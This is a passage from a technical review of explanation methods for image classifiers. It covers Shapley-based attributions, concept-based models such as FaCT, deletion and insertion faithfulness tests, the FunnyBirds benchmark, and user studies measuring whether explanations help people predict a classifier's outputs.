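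Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ω_i(Q, T₁)

Region T splits into T₁, which contains i, and its sibling T₂. Q is the set of regions already visible. The rule averages the case where T₂ is visible and the case where it is hidden, and repeats this down the tree. At the bottom, it divides the amount the last region adds to the score equally among that region's pixels.

The rule leaves out most combinations, such as those where half of the sibling is visible, but a full tree of depth d still needs on the order of 4^d evaluations, or about a million for ten levels. Rashid and colleagues therefore limit the number of evaluations and keep splitting whichever region has the highest total score.

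When the budget is limited, it matters how the tree divides the image. The standard software, SHAP, cuts the image into rectangles and may need many cuts to isolate an object such as a fox. *ShapBPT* builds its tree from the pixels up, merging neighbouring regions that have similar colours and a compact outline, and usually isolates the object in fewer cuts. In a study with 20 participants, people preferred its explanations.

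The tree also affects the scores themselves. The table continues the example in which either ear or the muzzle is enough.

| Arrangement | Left ear | Right ear | Muzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ears together, muzzle separate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Left ear and muzzle together, right ear separate | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The classifier treats all three features alike, but in the last row the right ear appears twice as important as the left only because the left ear shares a branch with the muzzle.

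Zhou and colleagues recognise that the results depend on the groups, and propose a segmentation that keeps coarse and fine regions consistent. Better boundaries may prevent some misleading results, but both trees in the table already consist of whole, properly nested parts. They also argue that ordinary Shapley values wrongly give almost nothing to pixels that duplicate their neighbours. If any one of 1,000 pixels is enough for a score of 1, each gets only 0.001, which is reasonable for one pixel, and the values still add up to 1. However, a reader looking at single pixels would see none that seemed important.

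### A classifier whose contributions add up

All these methods divide up the score of a classifier that wasn't designed for this. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead build a classifier whose score is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions.

They start with a B-cos network, which has no constant terms. For a given input, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W̃(x) that itself depends on the input. The whole network therefore reduces, for one image, to a single matrix. Into this network they insert a sparse autoencoder, also without constants, that describes the activity in one layer with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. The later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds from those concepts. The logit, which is the class score before the softmax, is then

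logit = Σ_k W̃_k · U_k

where U_k is the activity of concept k and W̃_k is its multiplier for this image. (The full formula also sums over positions in the image.) If two concepts have activities of 2 and 1 and multipliers of 3 and −1, they contribute 6 and −1, and the logit is 5. In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The same method divides each concept's activity among the pixels, so a reader can see where in the image it came from.

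The Naples framework keeps the residual but leaves it unexplained, whereas *FaCT* discards it. This lets *FaCT* account for the whole score, but it also changes the classifier. On ImageNet, the new classifier's accuracy was less than 3% lower than the original B-cos networks' accuracy.

Because all classes share the same concepts, the contributions can help explain mistakes. When the model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes.

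However, scores can add up exactly and still divide the credit incorrectly. In the two-ears example, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, but so do 1 and 0. The multipliers also depend on the image's other concepts, so removing a concept that supplies 4.3% of the logit won't necessarily lower the logit by 4.3%.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their measured contribution, using eight images from each of 50 classes. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by two other measures of importance, saliency and Sobol indices. The comparison with Sobol indices is less convincing, because the large number of concepts forced the researchers to use 4 sampling designs instead of the 32 used in earlier work. In early layers, a few concepts that are active in every image caused much of the sharp drop. These concepts affect the calculation but don't explain why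 the model classifies an image as a fox rather than a dog. When the researchers protected them from deletion, the sharp drop disappeared, though the researchers' measure still did best.

In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of 200 concepts from *FaCT* and 60 channels from an ordinary B-cos network on a scale from 1 to 5. Each concept or channel was illustrated by the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers found the *FaCT* concepts much more interpretable. For each of the 200 concepts, one group saw only the images, while another saw them with the pixels that had activated the concept highlighted. The highlighting helped most in early layers, where it raised ratings by about half a point. For a concept that responded to upward-facing curves, it raised them by 2.5 points.

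The plot of that comparison includes only concepts whose average rating without highlighting was 2.5 or less. Some of those low ratings were probably due to chance, so a second group might have rated the concepts higher even without highlighting. Volunteers still could not understand some concepts, although the concepts' contributions to the score were exact. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate.

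## Testing whether the classifier uses the features

An explanation can outline an ear neatly, give it an exact score and still be wrong about the classifier. The error is harder to notice when the unit is readable, because people also recognise foxes by their ears. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) warn of this confirmation bias and note that explanations people understand may still misrepresent what happens inside the classifier. A test of faithfulness therefore has to change the image or the classifier and check whether the scores respond as the explanation implies.

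### Images unlike anything in training

Deletion and insertion tests give the classifier pictures with holes in them, which probably never appeared in its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters. Suppose a network learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special blank symbol and records the drop in confidence. That symbol never appeared in training, so the network's response depends largely on the random values its weights started with. Training from different starting values could therefore give the same word a different importance.

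Earlier critics objected that nobody can tell whether such a drop comes from the missing information or from the unusual input. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained network, replacing the word clearly did cause the drop. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the network learned from its data, but this score partly reflects chance.

Their remedy is to also train the networks on inputs with most of the words blanked out. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six text collections. On one collection, removing the words that a random search had picked as important lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary networks but by only 32 in the retrained ones, so much of the original effect probably came from the unfamiliar inputs. All these experiments used text.

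Picard and colleagues found a related problem when they ran the deletion test on photographs. They compared more than 15 methods for making relevance maps, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods changed depending on what filled the deleted pixels, such as noise, a fixed value or a local average.

This happens even with a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs. Suppose the fox score is a + 3b, with a = 4 and b = 1. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 4, and setting b to zero lowers it by 3, so a map that ranks a first does better on this test. But adding noise to b changes the score three times as much as adding the same noise to a, so a map that ranks b first does better on a test that uses noise.

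The ranking was more stable in insertion tests, but this stability comes from a flaw in the tests. They start from an empty picture, and methods earned 80% of their insertion score while the images were still very unlike the training data. The tests therefore favour whichever map makes the picture look normal soonest. This probably gives large, coherent segments an advantage, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

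When a classifier has only two classes, there may be no neutral way to fill the deleted regions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes tests on a system that detects floods in radar images. The paper's deletion scheme depends on the class, because the system has no third class to predict when the evidence for one is removed.

### Larger units and steeper curves

Removing larger units takes away more of the picture at each step. Suppose a photograph consists of eight equal patches, and its fox score of 0.8 is the sum of their contributions: 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0. One explanation ranks the patches in that order, and another joins them into four pairs in the same order. The order of removal is the same for both, but the explanation with pairs scores better because each step removes twice as many pixels.

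| Steps | Drop with single patches | Drop with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Four steps remove half the picture with the first explanation and all of it with the second. The Naples group's 2022 perturbation curves are also based on step counts, so they could be distorted in the same way.

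Plotting the drop against the share of the picture removed controls for area. The drop is 0.5 at 25% removed and 0.7 at 50% for both explanations. Joining the points with straight lines and averaging over the whole range gives a drop of 0.61 for the patches and 0.60 for the pairs.

A second control is to remove the same units in random order. On average, this lowers the score by 0.1 per patch or 0.2 per pair, which gives an AOPC of 0.20 for patches and 0.40 for pairs. The ranking's AOPC is higher than the random one by 0.22 for patches but only by 0.16 for pairs, so the apparent advantage of the pairs comes from their size.

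*Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), a study of rock grains under the microscope, includes such a control. For each grain, the researchers averaged the results of deleting the same superpixels in three random orders. They plotted the scores against the share of segments deleted, which matches the share of area deleted only if the segments are about the same size.

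Requesting the same number of segments from two algorithms doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from *SUPERVISE* (2026), a benchmark for superpixel algorithms, one method returned 356 segments and another returned 427 when both were asked for 350. Researchers therefore need to match the number of segments the algorithms actually return.

A random baseline can also reveal that an explanation does worse than chance on a deletion test. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, tested explanations on 92 photographs of industrial defects. LIME's deletion score was 1.13, worse than the random map's 0.93 (lower is better), yet LIME located the defects better than the random map. Either LIME's ranking failed to reflect what the classifier used, or filling in the deleted areas disturbed the classifier, and we can't tell which from the deletion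 score alone.

### Features removed in different ways

Controlling for area doesn't make a segment comparable with a latent factor, because changing a factor can alter the whole picture. The new picture may also look entirely natural, unlike one with a segment full of noise. There is no common scale for a patch of noise and a change in hair length, so a steeper curve for one kind of feature doesn't show that it explains the classifier better.

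It is fairer to compare how well each method ranks its own features. The score can be the method's improvement over a random order, divided by the improvement of the best order found by searching. This score doesn't show which kind of feature explains more. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoided the problem by testing several importance measures on the same set of concepts.

Random orders are also a useful comparison when testing concepts. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) reports tests in which researchers deleted a network's internal feature maps in order of importance. Ranking the maps by how active they were did only slightly better than a random order, so strong activity is weak evidence that the network's output depends on a feature.

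### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids holes by rendering its own birds. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These allow 2,592 combinations, and the 50 species are a random sample of them. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints.

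Because the birds are computer models, the researchers can render the same scene again without the beak. They also removed parts from some of the training images, so an image of a beakless bird resembles images the classifier was trained on. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training treats all of them as correct.

To compare explanations in different units, they convert each one into five numbers, one per part. For a relevance map, they add up the pixels inside each part. They then measure three things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

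- **Completeness** is high if the parts that the explanation marks as important are enough to identify the species, if removing them changes the decision, and if the explanation leaves out parts that don't matter.
- **Correctness** compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the drops in the class score when each part is removed alone. It equals ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and 0 means exactly the reverse order.
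- **Contrastivity** tests whether explanations for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each of them. Guessing would score about 0.5.

The study covers 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method. The table shows some of them. Every row uses a ResNet-50 except the one for BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image patches.

| Method | Unit | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
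|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Pixels | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| LIME | Superpixels | 0.86 | Not defined | Not defined |
| BagNet | Small patches | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet, as published | Prototypical parts | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | Prototypical parts | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

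The published table gives LIME zeros for correctness and contrastivity, which lower its average to 0.29. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a map of highlighted and unhighlighted pixels, which has no ranking to test, although LIME's coefficients could have supplied one. The zeros therefore don't mean that LIME failed.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code. Correcting it raised ProtoPNet's correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and its contrastivity to 0.56. The original correctness corresponds to a rank correlation of about −0.5, which would mean that the explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse, a stranger result than being uninformative. Hesse and colleagues had attributed it to poor localisation and to similarities that make no sense to people.

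They also objected to how the framework interpreted ProtoPNet's explanations. It assigned the highest similarity to the whole rectangle around each match, which can cover almost the entire bird. When they used the similarity maps instead, they got the figures in the last row, including a correctness of 0.83, which is higher than that of any of the 24 original combinations.

This correction doesn't fix all of ProtoPNet's problems. In a separate check of 1,000 matched patches, Hesse and colleagues found that only 510 touched the same kind of part as the prototype they were matched to. About a quarter touched no part of the bird.

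No single size of unit was clearly best. Grad-CAM's correctness was 0.55 with the ResNet-50 but 0.75 with VGG-16, so the classifier can matter as much as the explanation method. BagNet had the highest average, perhaps because it processes patches almost independently, and a sum over regions describes such a classifier well.

Researchers still use the benchmark, for example to evaluate the methods for making relevance maps in *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). *SIC* (2025) reports a correctness score of 0.72 for its new classifier, but compares this with ProtoPNet's uncorrected score of 0.24.

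*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) used the birds to test newer classifiers with prototypical parts. It added a measure of consistency, which is high if a prototypical part always matches the same kind of bird part. One classifier, PIP-Net, had perfect consistency but a contrastivity of zero. Since guessing would score about 0.5, the explanations for the two species probably tied, which the formula counts as a failure. Another, ProtoViT, had a contrastivity of 0.92 but a consistency of zero. People asked only whether the parts looked coherent would have preferred PIP-Net.

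Removing a part in FunnyBirds doesn't separate the effect of its colour from that of its shape. The correctness score also misses the effects of combinations of parts, because it is based on removing one part at a time.

### The same idea with photographs

Researchers can't re-render an ordinary photograph without a part such as a beak. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) therefore divide ImageNet photographs into 16 equal squares and black out one at a time. They first fine-tune the classifier on images, half of which have a random square missing. They then compute the rank correlation between the relevance in each square and the drop in the class score when that square is blacked out. A correlation of 0 means no relation.

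The method deletes squares because the outline of a deleted segment can reveal the class. If the classifier were fine-tuned on images with segment-shaped holes, it might learn to predict the class from the shape of the holes. Using squares makes it awkward to test segments directly, but one can add up the segments' relevance within each square. Segments from different algorithms can then be tested in the same way.

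With a ResNet-50, the best method that works with any classifier reached a correlation of 0.25, whereas BagNet reached 0.80. Changing the filling to noise or blur hardly affected the ranking of the methods. Most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 with 64 squares, and higher with fewer, larger squares.

The test examines a fine-tuned classifier that differs slightly from the original. Fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs from 76.1% to 76.9% and changed its probabilities for the correct class by 0.05 on average, compared with a difference of 0.13 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The original and fine-tuned versions are similar, but someone auditing a classifier already in use would have to check that they agree on the images that matter.

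### Concepts that don't reproduce the decision

For concepts learned from a classifier's activity, Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. Setting a concept to zero may also affect other concepts, and can produce activity that no real image would cause. They instead ask whether the explanation is enough to work out the classifier's scores. For each class i, they calculate

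ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · cᵢₖ

where cᵢₖ is how strongly concept k is present and αᵢₖ is its stated importance. If "ear" has a strength of 2 and an importance of 3, and "fur" has 1 and 1, the predicted fox score is 7. The calculation is this simple because it stands for what a reader would have to do in their head.

They compare the predicted and actual scores for all classes, first directly and then as probabilities. The error in the probabilities is ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ is the probability the explanation implies. If the classifier gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation implies 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 0.2, because the explanation gives the second class 0.2 of the probability that the classifier gives the first.

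Before using the measure, they tested it on three artificial explanations. The first copied the weights of the classifier's last layer and was therefore perfect. The second had the right concepts but random importances, and the third had random concepts and random importances. The measured error was zero for the first explanation and large for the other two.

Older measures failed this test. The one introduced with ICE gave the random importances a perfect result because it never uses importances. One version of Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure reproduced the classifier's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the random one. The 9% may be due to poor training of the small network that this measure requires, but the 98% confirms that such a network can recover the classifier's decision from arbitrary directions.

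Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, using five concepts per class. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101. ConceptSHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method, CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, and MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions instead of one.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
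| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They also tested some of these methods on networks that recognise facial attributes and estimate age. The sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's own age estimates by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

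"None is faithful" is a harsh conclusion about an explanation that places 80% of the probability correctly, and the paper sets no threshold for passing. The test also requires more than some methods were designed to provide. CRAFT's importances rank concepts but weren't designed as weights in a sum, so some of its error may come from their scale. Most of the methods learn concepts from images of one class, while the test applies them to images of every class. The results, which apply only to the last layer, still matter to a reader who sees five concepts with scores and assumes that they account for the decision.

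### Three failures and the tests that find them

A feature can fail as an explanation in three ways, and each requires a different test.

| Failure | Example | Test that finds it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier doesn't use the unit | The explanation highlights an ear, but the classifier uses the grass | Remove the unit alone and together with others | Asking people whether the unit makes sense |
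| The classifier uses the unit, but its score is wrong | Removing the ear causes the largest drop, but the ear ranks fifth | Compare scores with measured drops, or predict the class score from them | Rebuilding the activity from the concepts |
| The unit mixes something used with something unused | One segment contains an eye and a branch, and only the eye matters | Remove the pieces separately, or change one property at a time | Any test that removes the whole unit |

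Removing only one unit can't prove that the classifier ignores it, as the example of the two ears showed. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) similarly argues against deletion curves because they stay high when an image contains several sufficient explanations, even if each is correct. Removing units in pairs, or adding one to an otherwise empty image, can reveal such duplicates.

Mixed units are the easiest to overlook because they pass the other tests. If removing the segment with the eye and the branch lowers the classifier's score by 0.5, an explanation that assigns the segment 0.5 is accurate, but a reader may still conclude that the branch matters. The SLIC segments that merged an identification code with blank paper had this fault. A prototypical part's match may depend on pixels outside the highlighted patch, so the test has to change the surroundings too. A latent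 factor that mixes hair length with age can't be cut into pieces, so testing it requires labelled examples or separate edits of each property.

### An order of checks

A practitioner can start with the cheap checks and stop as soon as one fails.

1. **Randomise the classifier.** Replace its learned weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the ranking of the units hardly changes, it comes from the image and not from what the classifier learned. Compare the scores, not the pictures, because a segmentation algorithm draws the same neat outlines for any classifier. Atoms learned from the classifier's activity have to be learned again.
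2. **Test the filling.** Show the classifier an image that consists only of the filling. Picard and colleagues found that, with most fillings, it still confidently chose a class. Use at least two fillings, and if possible fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with missing regions.
3. **Remove each unit alone, then in pairs.** Compare the drops with the explanation's scores.
4. **Draw the deletion curve against area.** Plot several random orders of the same units beside it. If the explanation doesn't clearly beat them, discard the ranking.
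5. **Split the highest-ranked units.** Test the pieces, and change colour or texture without changing shape.
6. **Plant a known answer.** Train a copy of the classifier on images with a deliberate shortcut, such as a small mark on every fox, and check whether the explanation finds the mark.

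## Testing whether people can read and use the features

Removing features and measuring the change in a classifier's score can show that it relies on a fox's ear, but only tests with people can show whether readers learn anything from an explanation. User studies seem to conflict. In some, people recognised discovered concepts easily, but in another they did much worse with them than with a plain grid of images. Differences in what participants had to do explain part of the conflict.

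| Task | Typical question | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise or name a feature | Which of these patches shows the same thing? | The feature |
| Prefer or rate an explanation | Which of these explanations is better? | Nothing, since any answer is allowed |
| Predict the classifier | What will it answer for this new image? | The classifier |
| Find its bias | Does it rely on the animal's colour? | The classifier |

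Suppose one fox classifier relies on ears and another on grass, and an explanation method draws the same neat outline of an ear for both. Everyone can name the ear, and most people will like the picture, so both explanations do equally well on the first two tasks. But someone who uses the explanation to predict how the second classifier will label a fox in snow will get it wrong. A feature that nobody recognises probably won't help anyone, so recognition is worth testing first, but success on that task doesn't show how well people will do on the other two.

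### Recognising and naming

In most of the surveys mentioned so far, including those for *DisParQ*, *FaCT* and the sparse autoencoders, people had to recognise or rate features. The survey in *ConEx* is similar. This 2026 method uses a language model to list typical attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model that accepts text then finds these attributes in photographs, and the method looks for the matching directions in the classifier's activity.

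Fifty-eight people saw photographs with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five that belonged to the same class. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two.

| Method | Right concept picked | Concepts recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
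| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure. In the last column, lower values are better because they mean people could tell the concepts apart. The first column is hard to interpret, since participants could pick up to three of the five concepts. If an answer counted as right whenever it included the match, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%, slightly more than ACE did.

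ConEx also has an advantage in this kind of test because its concepts begin as words, so it isn't surprising that people can turn them back into words. The method is unlikely to propose "snow" as a concept for "wolf", because the language model lists attributes of the class and a filter checks how well the concepts cover the object. *ConEx* presents this as a possible benefit, since human-aligned concepts may keep background artefacts out of explanations. But it would be a serious drawback for someone checking whether the wolf classifier relies on snow.

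In a second task, people rated sets of concepts from ten classes. The sets scored 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they matched the class. The paper takes these ratings as a sign of practical utility for human auditors, but the participants did no auditing and did not rate any other method's concepts for comparison.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tested something closer to latent factors. Their classifier describes an image by a small set of learned concepts, each either present or absent, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Seventy-two people each answered 18 questions, which asked them to find the image that didn't belong among images of one concept, choose an image that completed a set, or name the concept. Their accuracy was up to 25% higher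 at finding the intruder and up to 64% higher at completing sets than with BotCL, an older model.

Such tasks don't test how relevant a concept is to the species. The classifier's explanation for a photograph of a dark-eyed junco included concepts for the eyes and beak, the wings, and a tree trunk. The trunk was less relevant than the others, but a participant could name it just as easily.

The other 2026 study, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues' *SketchXplain*, replaces heat maps with line drawings. Its main test uses a classifier that recognises facial expressions from muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw. The method finds where each movement appears in the photograph, places strokes along the lines there, and adjusts the strokes until the drawing resembles the photograph.

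To measure how quickly people can read these drawings, Zhang and colleagues showed each image for 33 to 167 milliseconds in the main study, with random lines before and after it. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three muscle movements. Of the 466 people recruited, 176 passed the screening test, and each did 72 trials.

At the shortest duration, people identified the classifier's label more often from the drawings than from the photograph, perhaps because the photograph contains too much detail to take in. With more time, they did better with the photograph than with the drawings. They did worst at every duration with heat maps shown without the photograph. People recalled more of the relevant muscle movements from SketchXplain's drawings than from any other explanation at every duration except the shortest.

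We learn more about faces than about the classifier from these results. A plain outline, traced from facial landmarks without any information from the classifier, also beat the photograph at the shortest duration. SketchXplain's drawings have a further advantage because the method also pulls them towards the text of the predicted label for most of the process. If the classifier answered "happy" because of the lighting, the drawing would still tend to look happier, and participants would still "correctly" read it as happy. Zhang and colleagues say they asked which expression the picture conveyed, not what the classifier would predict, and acknowledge that they didn't test whether the drawings help people find the classifier's mistakes.

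### What users of a bird app wanted

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) asked people who already used a classifier what kind of explanation they would like. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, for about an hour each. The users ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked on it.

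Each of them saw three real identifications. One was correct, one was a mistake that even an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Four kinds of explanation accompanied each identification:

- a heat map over the photograph
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of named concepts that counted for or against the species
- prototypical parts, with boxes on the photograph matched to boxes on other photographs

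The users preferred the last two, which both work with parts, and said these resembled the way people explain how to identify a bird. They also found it easier to imagine using these two. One user asked about heat maps and example photographs, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Fourteen of the 20 users wanted to learn to identify birds better on their own, seven wanted to know when to trust the app, and four wanted to take photographs that the app could handle better.

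Parts also gave the users something they could check, which a blob of colour over the bird's head doesn't. One user said they would become sceptical if the explanation mentioned a long beak on a bird without one, and another said they would if the matched patches didn't look alike.

But the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they made the explanations themselves, without a classifier, and told the participants they had. The interviews are good evidence that people want explanations in terms of parts, at least when the parts are clear and correctly matched. They can't show that existing methods deliver such parts, or that users would notice when the parts are wrong. Before seeing any of the four explanations, eight users also asked for something much simpler, a display of the app's confidence.

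### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, some of the same researchers (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) had already tested real explanations in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They compared two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two classifiers that use prototypical parts, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree checks an image for up to ten parts, one after another. Most of the tests used photographs of birds, because few participants would know the species, and the researchers hid the species' names.

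In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the second, they saw four possible species for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four, when the classifier was right |
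|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Merlin's users had expected to lose trust when the matched parts looked wrong, but participants who were shown ProtoPNet's matched parts accepted 53.6% of the classifier's errors.

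The order in the table depends on the task, so it doesn't show that one kind of unit is better. ProtoPNet did best at separating right from wrong predictions, with a gap of 19.6 points between the first two columns, compared with 5.2 for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM was clearly ahead when people could compare four explanations side by side.

Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared when the classifier was wrong. Participants then picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. From the heat maps, they could still identify the classifier's choice 53.6% of the time.

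Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. The correlation between these ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative in both tasks, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that patches the network scores as similar may not look similar to people.

After pilot studies for *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues simplified the prototypical-part explanations. They left out ProtoPNet's scores and weights, showing only the matched patches, and showed only the last two decisions from ProtoTree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the parts by class is the opposite of how many such models work. It also considers detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. Another problem is that *HIVE*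 compared classifiers as well as explanations, because ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet are themselves classifiers.

Participants valued the explanations despite their modest results. They said they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as naming birds and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. If people will give up accuracy for explanations that leave them believing most of a classifier's wrong predictions, their preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work.

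### Predicting the classifier

A stricter test is whether people can learn to predict the classifier's outputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The new images came without explanations, so participants couldn't get the answer from a heat map that gave it away.

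One group saw the images and answers but no explanations. Another saw maps of what catches the eye in each image, which don't depend on the classifier. The second group served to test whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues measure the utility of explanations by dividing the accuracy of a group that saw them by the accuracy of a group that did not, and combining the three rounds. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. With Grad-CAM on photographs of huskies and wolves, accuracy was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without explanations. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which gives a utility of 1.34.

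| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Kit foxes and red foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching regions | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |

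Asterisks mark results that were significantly better than having no explanation.

The first classifier, which separated huskies from wolves, relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM's coarse maps helped most. The second had to separate two families of plants by details such as veins and leaf edges. For that task, no map was more useful than the plain gradients, which had been among the least useful for huskies and wolves. This is probably because an explanation works best when its level of detail matches the size of the clue, though the study didn't vary the level of detail separately.

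None of the maps helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show where to look but not what to look for. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. One would expect the difficulty with the foxes from Tversky and Hemenway's work, because the two species have the same parts.

Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps were useful. If anything, the two were weakly negatively related. Faithfulness is still worth testing, because a misleading map can't help anyone for long.

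All of these explanations were maps of pixels or small patches. *CRAFT* later ran the same test on learned concepts. In the husky-and-wolf and leaf scenarios, participants who received its concepts, each with a map of where it appeared, predicted the classifier's outputs better than those who had used any of the pixel maps. A second version showed only the concepts, illustrated with example crops. It also did well in those two scenarios, and it always did better than ACE's concepts.

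This is the best evidence that atoms learned from a classifier's activity can help people predict the classifier's output. Its weakness is that the paper's table reuses the earlier study's scores for the pixel maps and for the group without explanations. The people who saw the concepts were therefore recruited later and may have differed from the others.

The concepts didn't help with the foxes either. Concepts are meant to show people what to look for, so this is some evidence against the idea that the pixel maps failed only because they don't show that. It's also possible that the classifier's mistakes followed no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs. The classifier often confused these two species, and Colin and colleagues chose images so that half of its answers were wrong.

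### Finding the bias in Two4Two

Researchers can only infer what a classifier uses when it classifies photographs. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built Two4Two, a set of artificial images for which they could measure this. Each image shows an abstract animal made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. The animal is either Peeky, with one pair of legs moved inwards, or Stretchy, with that pair moved outwards. A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of these legs, and between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely.

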